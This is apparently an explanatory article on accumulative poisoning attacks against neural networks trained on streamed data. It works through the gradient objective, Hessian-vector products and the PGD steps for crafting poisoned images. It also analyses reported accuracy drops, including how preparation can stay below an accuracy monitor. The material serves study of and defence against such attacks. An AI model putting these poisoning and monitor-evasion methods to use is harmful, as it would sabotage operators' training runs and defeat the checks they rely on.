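At s = 0, the validation loss is 0.005. The validation gradient is 0.1 for u and 0.005 for s, and the trigger gradient is −0.9 for u and 0.405 for s. The inner product of the two gradients is 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.005 × 0.405, or about −0.088. An update on the trigger batch moves u to 0.19 and s to about −0.04. The validation loss rises by only 0.012, to 0.017.

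At s = 2, the validation loss is still only 0.037. But e² is about 7.4, so every entry in both gradients is 7.4 times as large as at s = 0. The trigger update now moves u from 0.1 to 0.765 and s from 2 to 1.70, and the validation loss rises to 1.60. With the same learning rate, the same batch raises the validation loss about 127 times as much as it did at s = 0.

| s | Validation loss before the trigger | Inner product | Rise predicted by the first-order formula | Actual rise |
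|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | −0.088 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.014 | −0.65 | 0.065 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.037 | −4.80 | 0.480 | 1.566 |

The table also shows how the tolerance γ affects the damage. If the attacker allows a rise of 0.01 during preparation, s can reach about 1.1 and the trigger does roughly 0.17 of damage. Allowing about three times that rise, 0.032, lets s reach 2 and increases the damage more than ninefold, to 1.57.

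The model at s = 2 can still learn from an ordinary batch. If the batch's loss is the same function as the validation loss, training on it moves u from 0.1 to about 0.03 and lowers the validation loss from 0.037 to 0.0025, so an operator watching this step would see an improvement.

Real networks may behave differently, because a clean trigger batch comes from the same source as every other clean batch. If one does damage after the accumulative phase, others might too. Pang and colleagues report the damage only for the chosen trigger batch, so it is unclear how specific the network's sensitivity is to that batch.

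The example is also easier for the attacker than the real task in one respect, because its gradients already oppose each other at s = 0. The angle between them is about 153 degrees at both s = 0 and s = 2, so all the extra damage comes from longer gradients. In the image experiments, a clean trigger batch still raised accuracy by 0.69 percentage points straight after burn-in. The preparation therefore had to turn a helpful update into a harmful one, and under the first-order formula, making both gradients longer would not have been enough.

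### What each poisoned batch has to do

The attacker can't set s directly. They can only alter the batches that arrive before the trigger, one at a time. Let g_clean be the gradient that the current batch would have produced unaltered, and g_poison the gradient it produces after the attacker has changed its images. At each step, the attacker tries to

maximise g_poisonᵀ [g_clean + λ ∇(g_valᵀ g_tri)]

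∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, so the last term gives the direction in which the inner product rises fastest. The positive number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the attacker gives to that direction.

The formula comes from applying the first-order approximation again. An update on the poisoned batch changes the loss on the clean batch by about −β g_poisonᵀ g_clean. The more closely the poisoned gradient follows the clean one, the more the model learns what it would have learned from the original images. The same update changes the inner product g_valᵀ g_tri by about −β g_poisonᵀ ∇(g_valᵀ g_tri). Aligning the poisoned gradient with this second gradient therefore lowers the inner product, which makes the trigger more harmful. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the attacker aligns the poisoned gradient with the direction they want the model to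 move away from.

In the two-parameter example, suppose the clean batch again has the same loss as the validation batch. At s = 0, the clean gradient is 0.1 for u and 0.005 for s. The gradient of the inner product is −0.764 for u and −0.176 for s. Ideally, then, the poisoned batch would produce the gradient

0.1 − 0.764λ for u, and 0.005 − 0.176λ for s

The choice of λ decides what happens next:

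- With λ = 0.01, both entries are positive. The update lowers u and also lowers s, so the model trains almost normally and becomes slightly less sensitive.
- With λ = 0.1, the entries are about 0.024 and −0.013. The update lowers u a little, which protects the validation loss, and raises s a little.
- With λ = 1, the entries are about −0.66 and −0.17. A single update raises u from 0.1 to 0.166, and the validation loss nearly triples.

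Only λ values between about 0.03 and 0.13 raise s without raising u at this point, and this range shifts during the attack. If the attacker keeps adjusting λ to keep u at 0.1, and every poisoned batch produces exactly the intended gradient, s reaches 2 after about 480 updates. Over those updates, λ has to shrink from 0.13 to 0.018. No single update changes s by more than about 0.013 or raises the validation loss by more than about 0.0005.

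This is a best case for the attacker. In a real network, they have to find pixel changes that produce a gradient close to the intended one, and the perturbation budget may not allow a good match.

γ and λ do related jobs, but they are not interchangeable. γ is a limit on the total rise in loss by the end of preparation, whereas λ is a weight in a trade-off at each step. Pang and colleagues give no formula for converting one into the other, and γ does not appear in their algorithm at all. In the image experiments, the accuracy floor takes its place. Their published comparison of different λ values covers only federated learning, where 0.02 worked well.

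### Computing the second derivatives

The gradient of the inner product seems to require a lot of computation. The inner product contains gradients, so its own gradient involves second derivatives, which measure how each entry of a gradient changes when each parameter changes. The full table of second derivatives of a loss is its Hessian, written H, which has d × d entries for a network with d parameters. ResNet-18, the image classifier in these experiments, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries.

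Fortunately, the attacker doesn't need the table. The product rule from calculus gives

∇(g_valᵀ g_tri) = H_val g_tri + H_tri g_val

Each term on the right is a Hessian-vector product, a list with one number per parameter. H_val g_tri is how fast the validation gradient changes as the parameters move along the trigger gradient. In the example at s = 0, it is about −0.860 for u and −0.088 for s. The other term, H_tri g_val, is about 0.096 for u and −0.088 for s. The two terms add up to the −0.764 and −0.176 used above.

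Software can compute these products without storing a Hessian. It computes the two gradients and their inner product, which is a single number, then differentiates that number with respect to the parameters, just as it would differentiate a loss. Pang and colleagues say the extra computation is two to five times that of running the network forward once. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with a machine-learning conference, gave figures of the same order. With the JAX library, one Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as an ordinary gradient on three standard architectures. With PyTorch, the library that Pang and colleagues used, it took four to five times as long on two of them.

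The attacker can also estimate the product Hv from two ordinary gradients, one computed at θ and the other at θ + εv, where v is the chosen direction and ε is a tiny step in parameter space, not the perturbation budget. Subtracting the first gradient from the second and dividing by ε gives approximately Hv. A smaller step reduces the error from curvature, but if the step is too small, rounding errors dominate.

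### Where the first-order formula fails

The derivation ignores curvature, and the example shows how much that can matter. At s = 2, the first-order formula predicts a rise of 0.48, less than a third of the actual rise of 1.57. Keeping one more term gives

damage ≈ −β g_valᵀ g_tri + ½ β² g_triᵀ H_val g_tri

*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* derives the same expansion for a different purpose, choosing synthetic training data.

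With the curvature term, the prediction at s = 1 is 0.139, close to the actual 0.131. At s = 2 it is 1.97, which is now too high. The remaining error grows with the cube of the step's length, according to *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026), and the trigger step at s = 2 is long.

*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) bounds the first-order error by half the largest curvature along the step times the square of the step's length. In the example, this bound is about 0.005 at s = 0 and 2.2 at s = 2. The first-order formula is therefore most reliable before the small updates accumulate and least reliable at the trigger.

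The first-order approximation is fairly accurate in ordinary training. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, a small language model, the error was generally below 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. But Pang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and deliberately moved their model towards parameters at which one update has an unusually large effect. They report changes in accuracy, not loss, so we can't tell from their results how well the approximation predicted the damage.

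An error in the predicted size of the damage is not necessarily a problem for the attacker, who only needs to know which direction increases the damage. But the formula can also miss good opportunities. Suppose u is exactly 0 in the example. The validation loss is then 0 for every value of s, so raising s does not change it. The validation gradient is also 0, so the first-order formula predicts no damage at any s. Yet the trigger update raises the validation loss by 0.005 at s = 0 and by 1.39 at s = 2. The attack would be best hidden in this case, but an attacker who followed the first-order objective would get no signal to raise s.

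### Current parameters in place of future ones

The attacker wants the two gradients to oppose each other when the trigger arrives, but doesn't yet know what the parameters will be then. Pang and colleagues therefore compute both gradients at the current parameters, θₜ, and repeat the calculation at every step. Zhu and colleagues restate the objective with the final parameters in place of θₜ, but an attacker still in the accumulative phase doesn't have those.

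The substitution involves a further simplification, because the per-step objective treats a gain in sensitivity as if it would last until the trigger arrives. Later updates may shrink or redirect the parameter change that produced the gain. An exact calculation would follow that change through every update before the trigger, as Wang and Chaudhuri did for linear classifiers.

The accumulative attack is itself greedy. The attacker plans for a later event but chooses each update to increase sensitivity as much as possible according to the current model. In the two-parameter example, this does not weaken the attack, because with u fixed the gradient of the inner product has the same direction at every s. In a large network, the best direction probably changes during the phase. Recomputing it for each batch helps, and the greedy approximation should improve as the trigger gets closer.

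### The choice of optimiser

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the image experiments used momentum, so the update on the trigger batch also included part of the earlier, poisoned updates. The measured single-step drop therefore results partly from those earlier updates, although the formula includes only the trigger gradient.

The mismatch is larger for Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the validation gradient must then be multiplied by this rescaled step instead of the raw training gradient. Scores based on plain gradient descent had a correlation with each example's contribution under Adam of only about 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another, while the corrected formula exceeded 0.99.

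An attacker who knows the optimiser could make the same correction, but Adam would also weaken part of the attack. A sudden, very long trigger gradient increases the divisor as well as the step. With the settings that Wang, Mittal and colleagues used for GPT-2, a gradient far larger than all the earlier ones moves each parameter by less than half the learning rate. Lengthening the trigger gradient, which accounts for much of the attack's effect in the two-parameter example, would therefore help the attacker little, although turning it against the validation gradient would still help.

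### Related effects in language models

The loss of a large model sometimes jumps suddenly during training without any attacker, and these spikes also depend on the state of the model. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training the Ling language models, attributes them to particular combinations of data and optimiser state. The longer spikes sometimes pushed benchmark results close to random guessing. The developers reduced the harm by skipping the affected updates and returning the data to the stream at a random later point. This makes sense if the same data is harmless when the model is in a different state.

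*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports less success with skipping. The training program skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average and went back to an earlier optimiser state, but more spikes followed. The paper concludes that an underlying instability in the parameters and optimiser state caused the spikes, not the individual batches. Both reports fit the general mechanism, but they are weaker evidence for the accumulative attack because nobody had prepared those models to be damaged by a chosen batch.

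A closer parallel is SEAM, a defence introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) to stop people from removing a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient on harmful data opposes the gradient on harmless data. Fine-tuning the model on harmful data then also damages its general abilities. SEAM's objective is nearly the same as that of Pang and colleagues, with harmful data in place of the trigger batch, but it uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it depends on their directions and not their lengths. SEAM also estimates the second derivatives from differences between ordinary gradients, with a step of 0.001.

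SEAM worked on language models with billions of parameters. The models kept their ordinary abilities until someone fine-tuned them intensively on harmful data, and then their performance collapsed. This suggests that a large network can have opposing gradients and still perform well before the harmful updates. But the collapse took a course of fine-tuning, not one update, and Wang, Zhu and Wang added a separate term to the objective because opposing gradients alone might do too little damage in a few steps. They could also change the model's parameters directly, whereas an accumulative attacker who alters images can change them only through small edits to pixels.

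## How are the poisoned images computed?

The attacker still has to find pixel changes that give each poisoned batch a parameter gradient close to the intended one. Pang and colleagues do this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for fooling trained classifiers, but they change the quantity it maximises.

### The limit on each pixel

The perturbation budget caps the l-infinity norm of the change, meaning the largest change to any single pixel value. The three budgets that Pang and colleagues tested correspond to these values:

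| Perturbation budget | On a scale from 0 to 1 | In colour levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 |
| 16/255 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

The more familiar Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, ranks changes differently. Changing a single value in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 gives a Euclidean distance of 1, while changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives about 1.74. The single-value change is smaller by this measure, but it exceeds a budget of 8/255 per value, while the faint change to the whole image stays within it.

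Faint changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear function, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose all 3,072 weights have a size of 0.01. Changing each pixel value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by less than 0.02. The attacker therefore uses a gradient to find which way to change each pixel value.

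### Projected gradient descent on one pixel

The gradients in earlier sections had one entry for each parameter. PGD uses a gradient with one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the attacker's objective would rise if that value increased slightly. At each step, the attacker computes

new value = clip(old value + α × sign of the gradient entry)

where α (alpha) is the step size. The sign is +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. With a separate limit on each pixel, this is the best small step according to the first-order approximation. Clipping, the projection in the method's name, returns any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest edge of it.

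Take the earlier example of a pixel with a value of 120 that may move anywhere between 112 and 128. With an unusually large step size of 5 levels, three steps might go as follows:

| Step | Value before | Gradient entry | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | +0.002 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 125 | +0.4 | 130 | 128 |
| 3 | 128 | −0.03 | 123 | 123 |

The second gradient entry is 200 times the first, but the pixel moves by the same amount before clipping. At the third step the gradient changes sign because the other pixels have also moved, and the best direction for this pixel is now down.

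The attacker must measure the allowed range from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a published attack that ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and mistakenly treated each round's result as the new original. The changes grew from 8 levels after the first round to about 16 after the second and 24 after the third, and could reach 160. Fort had co-designed the defence that the attack appeared to break, so he had an interest in finding a fault, but the attack's designers acknowledged the mistake. An accumulative attacker who keeps improving the same trigger batch over hundreds of updates could easily make the same error.

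### What the attacker maximises

An ordinary adversarial example is an image altered so that a finished classifier gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use PGD to look for the altered image x′ with the highest loss:

maximise L(x′, y; θ)

where y is the correct label and θ is the model's parameters. The accumulative attacker has no interest in whether the model misclassifies x′. They care about the update that x′ causes, so they

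maximise H(x′) = ∇L(x′, y; θ)ᵀ v

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and v is the target direction, g_clean + λ∇(g_valᵀ g_tri), from the previous section. H is high when the poisoned gradient is long and points in the direction of v.

PGD then requires the derivative of H with respect to each pixel. H already contains a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate twice, first with respect to the parameters and then with respect to the pixels. The software computes the parameter gradient, keeping a record of how it depends on the pixels, and takes its inner product with v to get a single number, which it can differentiate like a loss.

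The two objectives can conflict, as in a model with one parameter and one pixel. Let the model's output be θx, where x is the pixel value, and let the loss be ½(θx − y)². Suppose θ and y are both 1, x is 0.4 and the budget is 0.1. The attacker wants the update to raise θ. Updates move against the gradient, so the attacker needs a negative parameter gradient and sets v to −1.

| Pixel value | Loss | Parameter gradient, x(θx − y) | H |
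|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.245 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 (original) | 0.180 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

An attacker who wants a high loss lowers the pixel to 0.3, while an attacker who wants a high H raises it to 0.5. These directions match the derivatives at 0.4, where the loss changes with the pixel at a rate of θ(θx − y) = −0.6 and H at a rate of −(2θx − y) = +0.2. The pixel at 0.5 has a lower loss than the original but pushes the parameter slightly harder. In a real network, the loss on a poisoned image could be higher or lower than on the original, since H does not directly include the loss.

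*Witches' Brew* (2020) had already matched gradients by editing images, for targeted poisoning of fixed datasets, also with a single extra differentiation at each step. It computes all its poison against one trained model with fixed parameters, whereas the accumulative attacker starts a new search whenever the model updates. It also maximises the cosine of the angle between the gradients, because their lengths vary greatly during training. H, by contrast, is a plain inner product, so the attacker can raise it just by lengthening the poisoned gradient, as in the example above. The pixel budget is then the main limit on how large an update the batch can cause.

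### The published algorithm

The algorithm starts from the parameters after burn-in, θ₀, and from a trigger batch chosen in advance. For each incoming batch Sₜ, the attacker does the following:

1. Copy the clean batch. The copy is the starting point for the altered version, Aₜ(Sₜ).
2. Compute Gₜ = ∇(g_valᵀ g_tri) at the current parameters θₜ. This is the direction in which the trigger batch would become less harmful.
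3. Form the target direction v = g_clean + λGₜ and hold it fixed.
4. Take C steps of PGD on the pixels. At each step, compute H for the altered batch, move every pixel by α according to the sign of its gradient entry, and clip the result.
5. Pass the altered batch to the training program, which makes an ordinary update: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β∇L(Aₜ(Sₜ); θₜ).

After T batches, the attacker sends the trigger batch, and the update on it completes the attack.

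Holding v fixed in step 3 matters because the published formula for H uses the same symbol for the batch on both sides of the inner product. A stop-gradient instruction makes the software treat the second appearance as a constant. Without it, the search could also raise H by moving the target towards the images.

The published version recomputes Gₜ at every PGD step. This seems unnecessary, because the parameters and the validation and trigger batches stay fixed during those steps. An attacker could compute Gₜ once per batch.

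Standard PGD starts from a random point within the budget, but this algorithm starts from the clean image. That seems sensible because the clean image already produces the gradient that keeps accuracy up, and the attacker wants to depart from it only slightly.

In the image experiments, C is 100 and the step size is 2ε/C. With a budget of 8/255, each step moves a pixel by 0.16 of a colour level. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 50 steps, and 100 steps are enough to cross the whole allowed range. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the same rule with 40 steps.

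The search uses fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. An attacker who had to submit such files would need to round the final values, which would slightly change the gradients the images produce.

Three parts of the procedure are optional:

- The attacker can draw a new validation batch for each round. This should stop them from finding parameters that are sensitive only on one particular set of examples.
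- They can normalise the gradients, which means scaling them to a standard length. The search then concentrates on the angles between gradients, much as in *Witches' Brew*.
- They can poison the trigger batch and keep improving it as the parameters shift. The algorithm as printed starts with a clean trigger batch and has no line that changes it, so this requires a separate PGD search for pixel changes that lower g_valᵀ g_tri.

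### The computing cost

The 2.47 seconds per batch mentioned earlier is about 6% more than the 2.33 seconds greedy poisoning took on the same kind of graphics card, a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti from 2018. The gap is small because greedy poisoning also requires the attacker to differentiate twice, since the pixels affect the validation loss after the update only through the parameter gradient.

But Pang and colleagues measured both times with 10 PGD steps, and used 100 in the image experiments. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, the attack in those experiments took about 25 seconds per batch. Preparing 1,000 batches would then take almost seven hours instead of 41 minutes, and one card could keep up with only about four images per second. Searching for a better trigger batch in every round would add to that time.

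Fewer steps might be enough. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on ordinary adversarial examples, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. For several images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were similar. But they were maximising the loss, and a search for the right parameter gradient may take longer to converge.

The attacker could also divide the work among several cards. A batch's gradient is the average of its images' gradients, so in principle H splits into one term per image and the attacker can search for each image's changes separately. Batch normalisation, a component of the ResNet-18 network, complicates this. It rescales each image's features using averages over the batch, so a change to one image slightly affects the gradients of the others.

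### Can people see the changes?

Pang and colleagues call the changes hardly perceptible and print clean and altered images side by side as evidence, but they report no test with viewers. The l-infinity norm only roughly measures how visible a change is to people. Mądry and colleagues left better measures to future research, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly.

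Studies with larger images suggest that the changes may be easier to see than Pang and colleagues assume. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed bird photographs to 330 people and asked whether each one had been altered. Viewers usually missed the smallest changes, but recognised altered images more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and were looking for alterations, so someone casually browsing a dataset would probably notice fewer.

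In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (not visible) to 3 (annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8 levels but was above 2.5 at 16 and 32 levels. By this standard, changes at the two larger budgets used by Pang and colleagues would be plainly visible next to the originals.

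Whether people can see a change also depends on its pattern, so no single number of levels separates visible changes from invisible ones. In an experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), 42 people gradually increased a change to a picture until they could just see it. On a photograph of a cat, the typical threshold was 35 levels for a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels but only 12 levels for a square of 101 by 101. For a change to 288 red values, the threshold was 62 levels when the values were scattered at random and 37 when they were around the cat's eyes.

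CIFAR-10 images are a special case because they are only 32 by 32 pixels. At one image pixel per screen pixel, they are less than a centimetre wide on a typical monitor. Anyone inspecting one would have to enlarge it, and it would then look blocky even without an attack. The blockiness could hide some of the noise, but the images also have so little detail that a small change can obscure what they show. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated from a small human evaluation that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fitted their labels. Fort showed a lecture audience images of a house and a sea altered within the same budget. Given a short list of classes, most people took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain.

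Both results come from attacks on models designed to resist adversarial examples, and such attacks tend to produce changes that are more meaningful to people. The accumulative attacker works against an ordinarily trained network and isn't trying to make an image resemble another class, so the changes probably look more like random noise.

A reviewer would also have a harder task than most of these viewers, because they would not have the clean originals for comparison. They could check only a small sample of the 100,000 images in 1,000 batches. But the attacker alters every image by default, so even a small sample would contain poisoned ones. The largest drop from altered images required a budget of 0.1, roughly three times the level at which Redgrave and Czajka's viewers recognised most altered photographs. The most damaging version of the attack is therefore also the one a reviewer is most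 likely to notice.

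## How much accuracy is lost when only the images are altered?

In simulations by Pang and colleagues, an attacker who altered only images lowered a small classifier's accuracy by roughly 3 to 11 percentage points in one update. The much larger fall in their paper, from 82.09% to 27.66%, requires the attacker to alter model updates. Zhu and colleagues later found bigger drops from altered images, but the preparation often did so much damage that an accuracy monitor should have detected it.

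Pang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 model that had reached 83.38% accuracy after 40 epochs of training on clean data. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so one percentage point is 100 images. They don't give the length of the accumulative phase in the image experiments, but their released code may indicate it. One setting limits the federated attack to 1,000 steps, which matches the paper, and the command for the image attack sets it to 100. If the setting works the same way there, the attacker poisoned at most 100 batches after 20,000 clean ones.

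### What the preparation adds

The table shows the single-step drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with the optimiser's momentum at its normal value of 0.9. The attacker computes the pixel changes for a fixed trigger once, but keeps improving those for a re-optimised trigger during the accumulative phase.

| Perturbation budget | Poisoned trigger, no preparation | Preparation and fixed trigger | Preparation and re-optimised trigger |
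|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.27 | 3.31 | 5.26 |
| 16/255 | 2.53 | 3.54 | 8.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 6.91 | 11.04 |

With a re-optimised trigger, the attack does about four times as much damage as a poisoned trigger on its own. Some of that gain may come from a longer search. In the conference version of the algorithm, Pang and colleagues take one PGD step on the trigger for every step on the current batch, so at 100 steps per batch the trigger could receive thousands of steps. To isolate the effect of preparing the model, they would have needed to run an equally long search against an unprepared one.

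The clean trigger gives better evidence that the accumulative phase works, because the attacker does not alter it. The same batch raised accuracy by 0.69 points right after burn-in but lowered it by 3.95 points after the accumulative phase, with a standard deviation of 0.61 between runs.

At the two smaller budgets, a fixed poisoned trigger did no more damage than a clean one. The attacker computed the poisoned trigger's pixel changes from one set of model parameters, so the changes probably became less effective as the parameters moved away from that set. But Pang and colleagues don't state the budget for the accumulative images in the clean-trigger runs. If it was 0.1, stronger accumulative poisoning in those runs could also explain the result.

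The comparison with greedy poisoning is fair for single-step drops in accuracy but not for total damage, because the greedy attacker poisons one batch while the accumulative attacker poisons a whole series and then the trigger batch. A greedy attacker who poisoned the same number of batches would presumably reduce accuracy by much more than 2.86 points, although a monitor would have more chances to stop them.

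The largest drop in accuracy in the table was from 81.16% to 70.13%, meaning the model misclassified about 1,100 more test images after the trigger than before it. That would be a serious failure in many applications, but the model was still far more accurate than random guessing, which would score 10% with ten classes.

### Results that depend on raised momentum

Pang and colleagues got larger drops in accuracy with weight momentum, which means raising the optimiser's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1. An attacker who controls only the data can't make this change.

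| Trigger batch | Drop with momentum 0.9 | Drop with momentum 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.95 | 8.23 |
| Fixed, 8/255 | 3.31 | 4.36 |
| Fixed, 16/255 | 3.54 | 5.75 |
| Fixed, 0.1 | 6.91 | 9.56 |
| Re-optimised, 8/255 | 5.26 | 6.72 |
| Re-optimised, 16/255 | 8.92 | 11.09 |
| Re-optimised, 0.1 | 11.04 | 11.99 |

Pang and colleagues describe the increase in momentum from 0.9 to 1.1 as slight, but it changes how the optimiser behaves. If every batch produced the same gradient, steps with momentum at 0.9 would level off at ten times the length of a step without momentum. At 1.1, they would keep growing, and after 50 updates they would be more than 1,100 times as long as a step without momentum. Real gradients vary and partly cancel, so the growth would be slower, but training could still become unstable without any poison.

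The experiments therefore need a control with a momentum of 1.1 and only clean data. Pang and colleagues report none, so it is unclear how much of the extra drop in accuracy comes from the poisoned images. This is least clear for the clean trigger, where raising the momentum doubled the drop.

The results with momentum at 0.9 are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only alter images. The image attack command in the released code also uses this value.

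### A different kind of normalisation

Pang and colleagues repeated the tests after replacing the network's batch normalisation with group normalisation. Batch normalisation stores running averages during training and normally uses them to classify test images, so a poisoned batch could lower accuracy by distorting those averages. Group normalisation computes its averages within each image and stores none, which rules out this explanation.

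The attack still worked. A clean trigger raised accuracy by 0.59 points before the accumulative phase and lowered it by 4.68 points afterwards. The results with a poisoned trigger, again with momentum at 0.9, were as follows:

| Perturbation budget | Poisoned trigger, no preparation | Preparation and fixed trigger | Preparation and re-optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.66 | 4.78 | 5.74 (probably 4.74) |
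| 16/255 | 4.53 | 5.30 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.38 | 8.20 | 9.56 |

The 5.74 figure looks like a misprint, because the average accuracies in the same row, 80.00% and 75.26%, differ by 4.74 points. If 4.74 is correct, re-optimising the trigger made no difference at the smallest budget.

The final drops in accuracy are similar to those with batch normalisation, but the accumulative phase contributes less. A poisoned trigger alone does roughly two to three times as much damage to this network as to the one with batch normalisation, so the full attack less than doubles the drop instead of quadrupling it. The accumulative phase adds damage in both networks, but how much it adds depends on the architecture. Pang and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

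### Poisoning part of each batch

In the experiments described so far, the attacker altered every image. Pang and colleagues also tried altering smaller shares of the images, in steps of ten percentage points. The table shows some of the single-step drops in accuracy, with the accuracy just before the trigger in brackets.

| Share of images poisoned | Fixed trigger | Re-optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
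| 100% | 6.67 (81.64%) | 12.03 (77.98%) |
| 80% | 5.37 (80.03%) | 12.09 (80.30%) |
| 60% | 4.02 (81.06%) | 12.40 (78.54%) |
| 50% | 3.11 (81.57%) | 8.25 (79.39%) |
| 40% | 2.95 (81.60%) | 7.45 (81.31%) |
| 20% | 1.89 (81.35%) | 5.49 (81.90%) |
| 10% | 2.15 (81.43%) | 6.23 (81.37%) |

With a re-optimised trigger, accuracy fell by about 12 points when the attacker altered at least 60% of the images in each batch, except at 70%, where it fell by 9.99 points. The loss was smaller at lower percentages, but was still about 6 points when the attacker altered only ten images in each batch of 100. The attacker therefore doesn't need complete control of the stream, which makes the attack somewhat more realistic.

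A fixed trigger needed more poison. With 30% or less, accuracy fell by about 2 points, less than the 2.86-point drop that a poisoned trigger with a budget of 0.1 causes without preparation.

Pang and colleagues give no standard deviations for these figures, so small differences between neighbouring shares could be chance. They also don't say what perturbation budget they used or whether they raised the momentum. The results at 100% are closest to the earlier ones for a budget of 0.1. The drop of 12.03 is nearer to the earlier result with raised momentum (11.99) than to the one without it (11.04), so the re-optimised column may not describe an attacker who controls only data. In five of that column's ten runs, accuracy was below 80% before the trigger.

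### The cost to secrecy

Accuracy falls somewhat during the preparation, before the trigger arrives. With normal momentum and every image poisoned, average accuracy just before the trigger was between 80.0% and 81.4%, or about 2.0 to 3.4 points below its starting value. With raised momentum, the drop ranged from 1.9 to 5.0 points. The most damaging attack with normal momentum lowered accuracy by 2.2 points during preparation and 11.0 at the trigger.

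An accuracy loss of two or three points may not stand out when a model trains on streamed data. When Zhu and colleagues trained undefended models on 100 clean batches after burn-in as a control, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.3% to 84.4%. A monitor that stopped training after a two-point fall would therefore risk frequent false alarms.

The size of the monitor's test set also affects how easily a drop in accuracy can be detected. If an operator tests a model with 83% accuracy on a random sample of 500 images, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so a real fall of two points would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise in a single check. With 10,000 images, the standard error is below 0.4 points, and the same fall would be fairly clear.

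Pang and colleagues don't report a clean run as long as their accumulative phase, so some of the loss they measured might have happened without poisoning. Their results support the claim that an attacker can hide the preparation from a simple accuracy monitor, at least when momentum stays at 0.9.

### The larger drops in later tests

While evaluating their defence, Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of digits from house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small colour images in 100 classes). The table gives their results for undefended models.

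| Dataset | Accuracy at start | Poisoned batches before trigger | Accuracy before trigger | Accuracy after trigger | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 1 | 75.7% | 50.4% | 25.3 |
| SVHN | 94.6% | 3 | 85.4% | 70.4% | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.0% | 3 | 42.9% | 32.6% | 10.3 |

The total damage is much greater than in the original image experiments. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by almost 36 points in two updates, including 10.6 points before the trigger arrived. On CIFAR-100, the preparation lowered accuracy by 16.1 points, more than the 10.3 points lost to the trigger. Clean training lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on SVHN and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, so normal variation can't explain the early losses.

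Zhu and colleagues' main results contradict their claim that the accumulative images cause no significant fall in accuracy that a simple monitor might catch. The attack could still get past a monitor that ran only every ten or hundred updates, but it would do so by being fast rather than hidden. An attacker who relied on speed might not need a preparatory phase at all. Zhu and colleagues don't test greedy poisoning over the same number of batches, so their results don't show how much the two-stage design helped.

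Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues produced a better-hidden attack. They used an ordinary accumulative attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 model as the baseline for testing attackers who try to evade the defence. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 81.4% during preparation and then to 51.3% after the trigger, a single-step drop of about 30 points. The accuracy before the trigger would satisfy the 80% floor that Pang and colleagues used, and the drop is nearly three times the largest they got from altered images with normal momentum. This is the strongest result for a hidden image attack, but Zhu and colleagues don't explain why accuracy before the trigger was almost six points higher than in their main experiment.

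### Why the figures differ

The published settings explain little of the gap between the two papers. Zhu and colleagues built their code on the original code, and their example commands for the image attack use the same learning rate, momentum (0.9) and threshold, with a fixed poisoned trigger. With a fixed trigger and normal momentum, Pang and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 8.2 points when they altered images.

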